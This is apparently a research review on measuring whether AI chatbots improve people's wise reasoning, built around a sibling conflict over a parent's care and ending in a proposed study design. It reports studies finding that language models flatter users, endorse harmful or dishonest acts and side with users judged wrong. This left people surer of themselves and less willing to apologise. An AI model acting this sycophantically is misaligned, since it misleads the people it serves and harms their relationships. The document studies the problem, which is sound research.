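Everyone rated six statements about themselves from 1 to 7, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". They did this before the conversation and straight after it, and the 346 who came back did it again 14 days later. The average score rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.19. The difference was the same two weeks later. The effect was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and didn't detectably vary with personality.

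A difference of 0.19 points is small, about what we would see if the average person raised one of the six answers by one step. The effect size Mahjabin and Baten report (Hedges' g of 0.46) is not on the same scale as the gains of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations in the diary experiments. It matches what we get by dividing 0.19 by the standard deviation of people's *changes*, which was only about 0.40 because most people's answers hardly moved in a quarter of an hour. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores themselves (0.76) gives about 0.25, no more than people gained from writing about their day in the third person.

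#### Working out a reliable change

A rise in the average doesn't show how many people changed. To find out, Mahjabin and Baten calculated how far one person's score would have to move before random error became an unlikely explanation. The calculation needs the standard deviation of the scores at the start (0.763) and the reliability of the questionnaire (Cronbach's alpha of .864), and has three steps:

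1. The standard error of measurement is 0.763 × √(1 − .864), or 0.281. This is the typical error in one score.
2. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the standard error of a change is √2 × 0.281, or 0.398.
3. If nothing has really changed, 95 per cent of differences should lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The threshold is therefore 1.96 × 0.398, or 0.78 points.

A score is the average of six whole-number answers, so it moves in steps of one sixth. To pass the threshold, someone has to go up five steps, for example by raising five of their six answers by one point each.

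In the humility group, 14.5 per cent of people improved by at least that much, compared with 4.5 per cent of the control group. Reliable declines were rare (1.0 and 2.5 per cent). The lesson therefore produced a reliable improvement in about one extra person in ten. More than four in five people in the humility group showed no reliable change.

The threshold depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. Alpha leaves out variation between occasions, which hardly matters for a general questionnaire repeated after a few minutes but matters a great deal for the SWIS. With a standard deviation of 0.72 and an alpha of .90, the threshold would be 0.63 points. With the correlation of .48 between scores two years apart, it would be 1.44. If Maya's SWIS score rose by one point between two quarrels, the change would be reliable by the first threshold but not by the second. The second is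 the right one to use here, because a new conflict can change her score even if she has learned nothing.

#### More humble, or better informed about humility?

A reliable change is one that random error is unlikely to explain, but someone who deliberately chose higher numbers would also show one. This is a serious possibility here, because the chatbot had just spent twelve minutes explaining why people should be open to opposing views and revise their beliefs, and participants then answered questions about whether they do. One item, "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence", nearly restates the lesson. The control group talked to the same model for just as long, which rules out time and the novelty of a chatbot as explanations for the difference, but nobody had told that group that humility was desirable.

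The questionnaire also asks people to report on their general habits. Those habits can't change in twelve minutes, but people may come to see them differently or intend to behave differently from now on.

Mahjabin and Baten defend the questionnaire by arguing that behaviour is hard to interpret, since someone who stays polite in a disagreement may be humble or may just dislike conflict. They also cite evidence that social desirability doesn't unduly affect such questionnaires, which ask about particular tendencies rather than directly about humility. Scores also correlate with behaviour such as seeking information and acknowledging one's limits, they note.

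Mahjabin and Baten are right that no single behaviour would be a clean measure of humility. Their other two arguments are weaker because they rest on people who answered under ordinary conditions. A questionnaire can work well for people who have never thought about humility and badly for people who have just had a lesson in it. The correlations with behaviour also don't show that raising the score changes behaviour. Brienza, Kung and Chao's exercise raised SWIS scores but had no clear effect on donations. Mahjabin and Baten accept that their results don't directly establish any such benefits.

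They also point out that gains varied more in the humility group than in the control group (a standard deviation of 0.45 against 0.34), whereas adding a constant to everyone's score would have left the spread unchanged. This rules out a uniform shift but not a demand effect, which would also produce uneven gains because people differ in how closely they attend to a lesson and how much they want to please researchers.

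The 14-day result is better evidence, because a passing wish to please the chatbot should have faded by then, and the advantage hadn't faded at all. But participants answered the same six questions for the same researchers and may well have remembered what the study was about.

The lesson could also have lowered people's self-ratings by making them judge themselves more harshly. D'Alonzo and colleagues tested wording suggestions without such a lesson, and these didn't change how humble people said they were. Self-reported humility may therefore rise mainly when people learn what humility is and why it is good. This pattern is consistent with both a real change of outlook and a demand effect.

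Whichever reading is right, the experiment tested a lesson from an AI rather than an AI's help with a decision. It also had no group that received the same lesson from a teacher or a leaflet, so it can't show that the AI was necessary.

### Chatbots that argue back

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 1,035 Americans. Participants first gave their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Each then wrote a few sentences about the issue on which their view was most extreme, and a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini argued against that view. Participants had to send the chatbot at least six messages.

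Hruschka and Appel varied the chatbot's manner:

- A blunt version presented its counterarguments firmly, without softening them.
- A receptive version hedged its claims and acknowledged the other person's points.
- A listening version did the same and also ended its messages with techniques from active listening, mainly questions about the person's view.
- A control version chatted pleasantly about firefighters.

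If Maya were arguing with the listening version, it might agree that two falls since the spring are frightening, point out that many people decline after a move, and ask what her father would miss most about his house. The blunt version would make only the point about decline.

Afterwards participants rated four statements measuring their humility about the issue they had discussed, including one about being open to new information that might change their view. Across the two experiments, the listening version raised the humility score by 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). The first experiment measured humility only after the conversation. The second also measured it beforehand, and on a scale from 1 to 7 it rose about a quarter of a point more with the listening version than with the blunt one.

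A demand effect is less likely here than in the twelve-minute lesson, because the chatbot never told participants that humility was the goal. The questions also concerned a single issue, and a person's attitude to one issue can shift in one conversation. But participants answered immediately afterwards, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

In the first experiment, Hruschka and Appel found no sign that the receptive version moderated people's views by making them humbler, and they dropped it from the second. It differed from the listening version mainly in asking no questions, so the questions may have mattered most. However, they caution that their design doesn't allow a fine comparison of the two versions.

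Compared with the chat about firefighters, the blunt and listening versions made people's views less extreme by almost the same amount (0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations), but only the listening version made people humbler and warmer towards those who disagreed with them. A researcher who took a more moderate opinion as a sign of wiser reasoning would have rated the two versions equally.

Greater openness isn't always an improvement. Hruschka and Appel chose issues where they thought moderation was a reasonable goal, but they warn that the same techniques could make people more receptive to racist or undemocratic views.

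### Chatbots that take the user's side

In conversations about personal problems, most chatbots are more likely to show sycophancy than to argue. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people in a quarrel.

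The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so much more often. The models also endorsed the action in 47 per cent of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The third test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

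Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This presumably means 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so today's rates may differ.

#### Certainty, repair and letters

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects on users. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table gives the difference in ratings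 between the sycophantic and critical versions, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

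The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read about. They may also have already made up their minds about parts of their own quarrels. Even so, one point on a seven-point scale is a large difference after one conversation.

Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) reports that participants in the live chat also wrote a letter to the friend or former partner in their conflict. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75 per cent of letter writers apologised or admitted fault after the critical version, compared with 50 per cent after the sycophantic one. This is nevertheless the most useful result for judging a tool like Maya's chatbot, because it measures what people did rather than how they answered a rating scale.

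Sycophantic replies had similar effects on people's judgments whether they were warm or machine-like, and whether they were labelled as human or AI, although people trusted those labelled as human more. The effects were stronger for participants who thought their adviser was objective, and many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

#### Were people reasoning worse?

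Being surer of oneself isn't always a mistake. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so people who felt more in the right were at least moving away from that consensus. The live chat had no such verdict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

People were randomly assigned to the chatbots, so the two groups should have been equally to blame for their quarrels on average. Yet one group rated itself a point more in the right than the other did. At least one group's judgment must therefore have reflected the chatbot's attitude more than the facts, though the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

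The study also didn't measure wise reasoning. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often than the critical ones, so it seems likely that their readers would have scored lower on perspective-taking, but nobody scored the letters for it. Whether a letter contains an apology can't replace that score, because Maya's better-day answer earned 7 out of 8 without one.

#### A published objection

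*In defense of social friction*, a commentary that *Science* published in the same issue, accepts that sycophantic AI distorts social judgments. In July the journal printed a more critical letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), along with a reply. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes both at length. Meng agrees that training models on users' preferences will predictably produce sycophancy, but doubts whether popular online comments and expert answers show how people respond to one another in real life, where friends also flatter each other. Meng adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and so attract fewer users.

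In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is perfect, because people treat the same chatbot as adviser, editor and neutral outsider. For their baseline, they chose people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect the same neutrality from a chatbot. They got similar results with paid online workers. They write that it is still an open question whether close friends would differ more or less from the models.

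Meng's objection applies to the test of the 11 models but not to the experiments, which compared two chatbots with each other and needed no human baseline. It also matters for what Maya should do instead of talking to the chatbot. If her best friend would also tell her that she is right and her brother is selfish, talking to the friend might be no better for her reasoning.

### Flattery compared with neutrality

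Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed people's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. They had no neutral version, as they acknowledge, because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The difference in people's certainty could therefore arise because endorsement made them more certain, because disapproval made them less certain, or both.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues including Cheng and Lee, did test a neutral chatbot. In its longest experiment, 1,364 people were split into four groups: a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that offered counterarguments, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day for three weeks.

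The sycophantic chatbot had no effect on intellectual humility compared with the neutral one (d = 0.01). If the four groups were about equal in size, the experiment rules out a difference of much more than 0.15 standard deviations in either direction. In a separate experiment, 1,099 people each had one conversation with a chatbot about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more, and showed no less perspective-taking, than those who talked to the neutral one.

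These results suggest that criticism accounts for a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. There are other explanations. If people hear neutral replies as approval, both of Ibrahim's groups received some approval, and comparing them would hide its effects. A general humility score might also miss a change in how someone sees one quarrel, because a person can become quite sure that the other side started it while remaining humble about most things. An experiment with flattering, neutral and critical chatbots that scored people's reasoning about one real conflict could separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have published one.

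Ibrahim and colleagues found that after three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. In another experiment, a single sycophantic conversation led people to expect that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

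This could matter more to Maya than a small change in her score. If an hour with the chatbot leaves her feeling that she has talked enough, she may never ask her brother why he objects. Neither the SWIS nor a coded account of her reasoning that evening would show what she missed.

### Growing surer without learning more

Sycophancy could weaken the recognition of uncertainty even in someone who reasons perfectly well from what they hear. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

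probability of a hypothesis after the evidence ∝ probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true × probability of the hypothesis before

Suppose Maya thinks her brother is either avoiding responsibility or frightened of care homes, and considers the two equally likely. She mentions the first idea, and the chatbot offers a reading of one of his text messages that fits it. She assumes that such a reading is twice as likely to turn up if he is avoiding responsibility as if he is frightened, so her probability that he is avoiding responsibility rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A second reading of this kind raises it to 80 per cent, and a third to 89 per cent.

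Each step in her reasoning would be correct if the evidence depended on what her brother is like, but the chatbot chose its readings to fit what she had said. Had she mentioned his fear instead, it would have offered three readings that fitted fear, and she would now be 89 per cent sure of that. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that when the evidence comes from the user's own hypothesis, each user becomes more certain, but users as a group get no closer to the truth.

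In one experiment, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely they were to be right. GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people start with a narrower guess, such as "goes up by two".

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | People who found the rule |
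|---|---|
| At random from even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but praise for the user's thinking | 11.8% |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

People using the ordinary chatbot did as badly as those using the one instructed to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose about as much. People did best with the random version, which gave evidence unrelated to their guesses. More people dropped out of that version than the others, but even if all of them would have failed, about a quarter of its users would have found the rule. Contradicting people's guesses wasn't significantly better than confirming them, so disagreement alone may not help much.

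Unlike the puzzle, Maya's decision has no correct answer. But parts of it depend on facts, including what her brother is afraid of, and the result applies fairly directly to those parts.

Not every experiment has found that chatbots harden people's opinions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with an ordinary model slightly weakened people's existing leanings, compared with a control group. A more sycophantic version of the model had no clear effect in either direction.

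Sycophancy can also raise people's opinion of themselves, which would distort any self-reported measure. Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after briefly talking to an agreeable chatbot. The effect may not build up with use, since after three weeks Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant sign that people rated themselves more favourably relative to the average person.

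### What users prefer

People generally prefer sycophantic chatbots. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, they rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and in the live chat were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47.

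User satisfaction therefore can't replace a measure of reasoning, because a developer who judged chatbots by it would tend to pick the version that leaves people most sure of themselves and least inclined to apologise.

Treating dissatisfaction as a good sign would also be a mistake. Hruschka and Appel's participants were far more willing to talk again to the listening chatbot than to the blunt one (d = 1.35), and it was the listening chatbot that made them humbler. People can enjoy a conversation whether or not it helps them, so their enjoyment is little evidence either way.

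### What remains without the chatbot

Nearly all these experiments measured people during the conversation or within minutes of it. Hruschka and Appel also tested whether a change in how people wrote would carry over to a later exchange. Participants who talked to the listening chatbot wrote more receptively during the conversation, with more hedging and acknowledgement, than those who talked to the blunt one (d = 0.61). The difference was gone a few minutes later, when they replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, so scoring only the conversation would have overstated the lasting effect.

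How people use an AI may affect how well they reason without it later. In *Borrowed or kept?*, some participants had to adopt an AI system's output in a writing session, while others had to commit to their own position before consulting it. Twenty minutes later, everyone worked without the tool. Those who had adopted its output reasoned worse than people who had never used it, while those who had started from their own position did no worse. The first group may have had less practice because the AI had done the first task for them. The experiment didn't measure wise reasoning, but the same thing could happen to Maya if she asks the chatbot what her brother is thinking before trying to work it out herself.

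## How should a study of AI-assisted deliberation use these measures?

Researchers need several measures to find out whether a chatbot helps people like Maya reason, and they should collect most of them after the conversation with the chatbot has ended. The hypothetical study below has about 1,140 participants, who each disagree with a sibling about the care of an ageing parent. Some discuss the conflict with an AI, some read about such decisions and some think alone. The main outcome is how well they reason about the conflict the next day, without help.

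### The participants and the groups

If the study covers only one kind of decision, its results will apply more narrowly, but raters will need only one codebook and everyone in the reading group can read the same text.

Participants describe their conflict before they learn which group they are in, so that nobody can switch to a more flattering conflict later. The choice of conflict matters a great deal. In *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) asked people about three recent disagreements: one of their own choosing, one in which they had been wrong and one in which they had been right. Among 633 North Americans and 2,567 Honduran villagers, 74 to 81 per cent of the variance in reported humility was within individuals rather than between them.

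The researchers also need to handle painful topics with care. In *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a study of an AI tool for couples, participants listed topics they might argue about and left out any they considered too sensitive. The study then balanced conflict intensity across conditions. In the study proposed here, participants rate how heated their quarrel is, and the researchers randomise heated and mild quarrels separately so that each group gets a similar mix.

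Each session lasts 40 minutes. The AI group uses an ordinary chatbot, and the researchers record the chatbot's version and instructions and save the conversations. The reading group gets a fixed text about moving into care, staying at home and why siblings often disagree. If this group does as well as the AI group, the text would have been enough. The third group thinks alone and may take notes. The researchers use a smaller fourth group, described below, to check for faking.

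### What to measure, and when

| Time | What participants do | AI allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| A week before the session | Reflect aloud on the conflict | No |
| End of the session | Write a message to their sibling | Only in the AI group |
| The next day | Reflect aloud on the conflict again, then list the sibling's reasons | No |
| A week after the session | Work through a new dilemma | No |
| Two weeks after the session | Report what they have done about the conflict, then complete the SWIS | No |

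Every group should do every task, because the tasks themselves can change scores. In a study described in The Psychologist, keeping a diary seemed to make people's reasoning wiser over time.

#### The unaided reflection

On a video call, an interviewer asks Maya the Waterloo questions: what will happen next, why, and what should be done. She speaks without notes, so she can't read out the chatbot's sentences. Someone other than the raters then removes any mention of a chatbot from the transcript, and two trained raters score it without knowing her group.

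This is the best main outcome because it concerns the decision Maya faces. Waiting until the next day gives everyone time to reflect, and that is the day she has to write to her brother. She may still repeat ideas the chatbot gave her, so the study also needs an unaided follow-up task.

#### A new dilemma

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable material for that task. The researchers started with 200 everyday dilemmas from MoReBench, a benchmark that tests the moral advice of chatbots. They kept a dilemma only if two language models identified the same conflicting values in it and judged it open to reasonable disagreement. Eighteen passed, and the study used eight. In one, someone must choose between a close friend's birthday and preparing a presentation for work. In another, someone considers leaving a stable job for an art residency.

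The birthday dilemma suits this study better because it involves a friend whose feelings the participant might consider and with whom they might compromise. Language models judged whether the dilemmas were open to disagreement, so researchers should first check that people disagree about them. The study should also use at least two dilemmas, randomly assigned within each group, so that the result doesn't depend on a single story.

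A live conversation would be a harder test. Maya might find it easy to imagine an opposing view in a quiet interview, but much harder when someone is arguing for it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then to a person for about ten. The person had instructions to disagree with them, but didn't know the hypotheses or the participant's condition and couldn't see the earlier chat.

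#### The SWIS

The SWIS comes last because its 21 items describe what the raters are looking for. Participants answer it about their latest conversation with their sibling since the session. In a copy of the recall form, Good Medicine's *event reconstruction for swis questions*, participants report "what you actually did as the situation unfolded". Researchers should keep that wording rather than ask, as Xu and colleagues did, how useful each strategy would be.

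Some participants won't have had a conversation to report. In the study of expected conflicts that Ellwood describes, about one in five of the conflicts hadn't happened two weeks later. The chatbot may also reduce the number of conversations if it leaves people feeling they have talked enough. The researchers should therefore report how many people in each group spoke to their sibling, and not simply drop those who didn't.

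#### The sibling's report

Maya's opinion of her own wisdom can't replace her brother's account of how she behaved. Dawn (2014) reports that Uwe Redzanowski and Judith Glück found no correlation between people's ratings of their own wisdom and their peers' ratings of them.

Before the session, Maya's brother, with his consent, privately gives the researchers his main reasons for wanting their father to stay at home. The day after the session, Maya lists what she thinks his reasons are and says how sure she is. Two weeks later, the researchers ask him factual questions, such as whether she has asked him why he objects and whether anyone has asked their father what he wants. The question about their father adds something the SWIS lacks, since it has no items about third parties.

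*ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure with ten couples. Each partner recorded what they had been thinking during a real text-message quarrel and corrected an AI system's guesses about the other's thoughts before seeing the other's version. In an early trial that began with the partner's thoughts, one person realised, "I was writing what I felt, not what he felt." Maya should therefore state her own reasons before she guesses her brother's.

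A participant's confidence is worth recording because it can rise when her accuracy doesn't. Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* reports that across the 25 experiments in Eyal, Steffel and Epley's *Perspective mistaking*, telling people to adopt someone's perspective made them, if anything, less accurate and more confident. Zhang and colleagues note that asking the other person did improve accuracy.

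Suppose Maya's brother lists three reasons: the hospital ward where their mother died, a promise to their father, and the fees. Maya guesses the ward and the loss of the house, so she matches one. She might have matched it by naming something that worries most families. To check, the researchers also compare her guesses with the lists of other participants' siblings. If she matches an average of 0.6 reasons per list, her advantage with her own brother is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 reasons.

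Ratings of how well Maya listened would be less useful. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults, in which speakers rated listeners who disagreed with them as worse than listeners who agreed, even when both had listened equally well. Maya's brother might give her a low rating because she still wants the care home, and a chatbot that persuaded people to give in would seem to have taught them to listen. He can answer "Did she ask for your reasons?" more objectively.

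#### A later act

Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to repair a conflict, but not whether they did. In this study, both siblings report whether Maya has tried, for example by phoning to apologise, asking about her brother's worries or suggesting a next step. An attempt counts even if he rejects it. More attempts aren't always better, since some participants will have nothing to apologise for.

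If participants share a message they sent, software can score it too. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* presents an algorithm that measures how far someone's language shows thoughtful engagement with opposing views. Its research, with 17,184 people in all, also examined how such language affects the other party. But Maya's chatbot may have written the message, so a high score would not show that she reasoned well.

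#### Liking and values

A short questionnaire asking the AI group how much they like the chatbot helps with interpreting the results. The Constructive Dialogue Institute's *Building a Culture of Constructive Dialogue on Campus* summarises a study of 937 people in which those who felt warmer towards their conversation partners also gained more humility. That gain might be a real benefit of a friendly conversation, but people who like a chatbot may also give answers that make it look good.

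Before and after the session, all groups also complete a values questionnaire, such as the 21-item one Park and colleagues used. It can detect changes in what people care about that a wise-reasoning score would miss.

### Why report the components separately?

Averaging the four components can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the AI group scores 0.3 points higher than the group that thought alone on search for compromise, 0.3 points lower on perspective-taking, and the same on the other two. The average difference is zero, yet the chatbot has led people to make more offers while thinking less about what the other person wants. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots' replies mention the other person and their perspective less often, so such a chatbot could easily have this effect.

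The components also differ in how well self-reports match raters' judgments. Brienza and colleagues used people's SWIS answers about Crimea to predict raters' overall scores for their texts. The estimates were .29 for compromise, .27 for change, .18 for perspective-taking and .11 for humility, and the humility estimate was not statistically significant. A rise in self-reported humility therefore needs more support from other measures than a rise in self-reported compromise.

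The average should still be the main outcome, because testing every component separately raises the risk of a false positive. With four independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Researchers can correct for this by testing each component at the 1.25 per cent level, but they would then need about 42 per cent more people to detect an effect of the same size.

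### How many people?

A common standard is 80 per cent power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. For a comparison of two equal groups with a two-sided 5 per cent test, the number needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power.

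| Effect to detect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.46 | about 74 |
| 0.3 | about 174 |
| 0.2 | about 392 |

It would be a mistake to plan a study around the effect of 0.46 that Mahjabin and Baten reported for their humility lesson, because that effect is only about 0.25 on the scale used here. A study with 74 people per group would detect an effect of 0.25 only about one time in three.

An effect of 0.2, at the lower end of the gains from keeping a diary, is a safer target. If scores on the first reflection correlate with later scores at .48, as people's coded accounts did in the four-week diary experiment, using them as a predictor removes 23 per cent of the unexplained variance and reduces the number of people needed in each group from 392 to about 302. Mahjabin and Baten lost 13.5 per cent of their participants over two weeks. Allowing for similar losses, the study needs about 350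 people in each of the three main groups, or 1,050 in all.

Park and colleagues needed only 75 to 100 people to detect an effect of about 0.3, because each participant judged all the AI advisers. That design wouldn't work here, since once the chatbot has given Maya its ideas about her father, she can't think the problem through without them.

The siblings' reports will have less statistical power. If 60 per cent of siblings take part, there will be about 210 reports per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.27 standard deviations but not 0.2. Siblings who agree to take part are probably on better terms with their brother or sister than those who refuse.

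The scoring workload is manageable. If each next-day reflection takes a rater five minutes, having two raters score all 1,050 would take 175 hours in total. A language model could score the other texts if people check a sample from every group.

### A group told to look wise

The fourth group has about 90 people, who also think alone. The researchers give them a list of the four components before the next-day reflection, the new dilemma and the SWIS, ask them to appear as wise as possible, and offer a small prize to the highest scorers. The list makes this a demanding test of the measures, but it is fair because people in the AI group may have picked up the same ideas from the chatbot. If 75 people finish, comparing them with the 302 who thought alone and answered normally would detect a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations.

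Suppose the people told to look wise score 0.8 standard deviations higher on the SWIS but only 0.1 higher on the reflection. Faking could then easily explain a gain of 0.3 in the AI group on the SWIS, but it would be hard for faking to explain the same gain on the reflection. If the instruction raised both scores by 0.8, the researchers would have to rely more on the siblings' reports and on what people did.

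This group shows how far people can raise each score when they try, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the AI group tried. Some of this group's gain on the reflection may also be real.

### How to read the results

The table compares the AI group with the group that thought alone, except where it mentions the reading group.

| Result | Most likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores only for the message written with the AI | The chatbot improved the text, not the person's own reasoning | Whether siblings found the messages helpful |
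| Higher SWIS scores, but not higher coded scores | People think better of their own behaviour, or want to please the researchers | The siblings' accounts of the same conversations |
| Higher coded scores, but lower SWIS scores | People reason better and judge themselves more strictly | Whether they understand their sibling's reasons better |
| Higher scores for the next-day reflection, but not for the new dilemma | The chatbot helped with this conflict, or people remembered its suggestions | The conversation logs |
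| Higher scores everywhere except in the sibling's report | People think about their sibling more, but neither understand nor treat them better | Whether they asked their sibling anything |
| Higher scores for the reflection and, a week later, the new dilemma | People learned something they can use without help | Whether they also moved towards the chatbot's opinions |
| Equally high scores in the AI and reading groups | The information helped, and the conversation added little | Whether the reading group also did better on the new dilemma |
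| Lower scores for the new dilemma | Relying on the chatbot may have weakened people's own reasoning | Whether the people who let it do most of the thinking scored lowest |

If the AI group and the group that thought alone have the same average, the result would still rule out a benefit as large as 0.2 standard deviations. With 302 people per group and the first reflection as a predictor, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.14 standard deviations either way.

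A lasting difference is strong evidence that the chatbot changed something, but the change may not be an improvement. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. One chatbot argued for following moral rules and the other for maximising overall well-being. Each moved people towards its own principle. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured overall well-being. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

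The two chatbots taught opposing principles, yet both had a lasting influence. Researchers should therefore record what participants decide as well as how they reason. If Maya and most others in the AI group come to favour care homes while the other groups remain divided, the chatbot may have persuaded them, even if their scores for humility and perspective-taking also rose.

### When should something else be the main outcome?

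If a question has a correct answer, accuracy should come first. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) tested an AI tool that looks for flaws in people's reasoning about house prices. Because houses have actual prices, they could measure how often people followed the AI when it was wrong. The tool reduced this over-reliance, but it also made people more likely to ignore good advice and required more mental effort. A wise-reasoning score could have missed both the benefit and the drawbacks. Accuracy should also come first for the factual parts of Maya's problem, such as what a care home costs or how likely her father is to fall again.

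When someone is in danger, the main outcome should be whether they get help. If Maya suspected her brother of taking their father's money, a chatbot that encouraged her to see both sides and find a compromise might raise her wise-reasoning score while leaving her father unprotected. A study of such cases should measure whether people recognise the danger and act on it.

A chatbot trained to raise wise-reasoning scores also needs a different main outcome, such as the siblings' reports.
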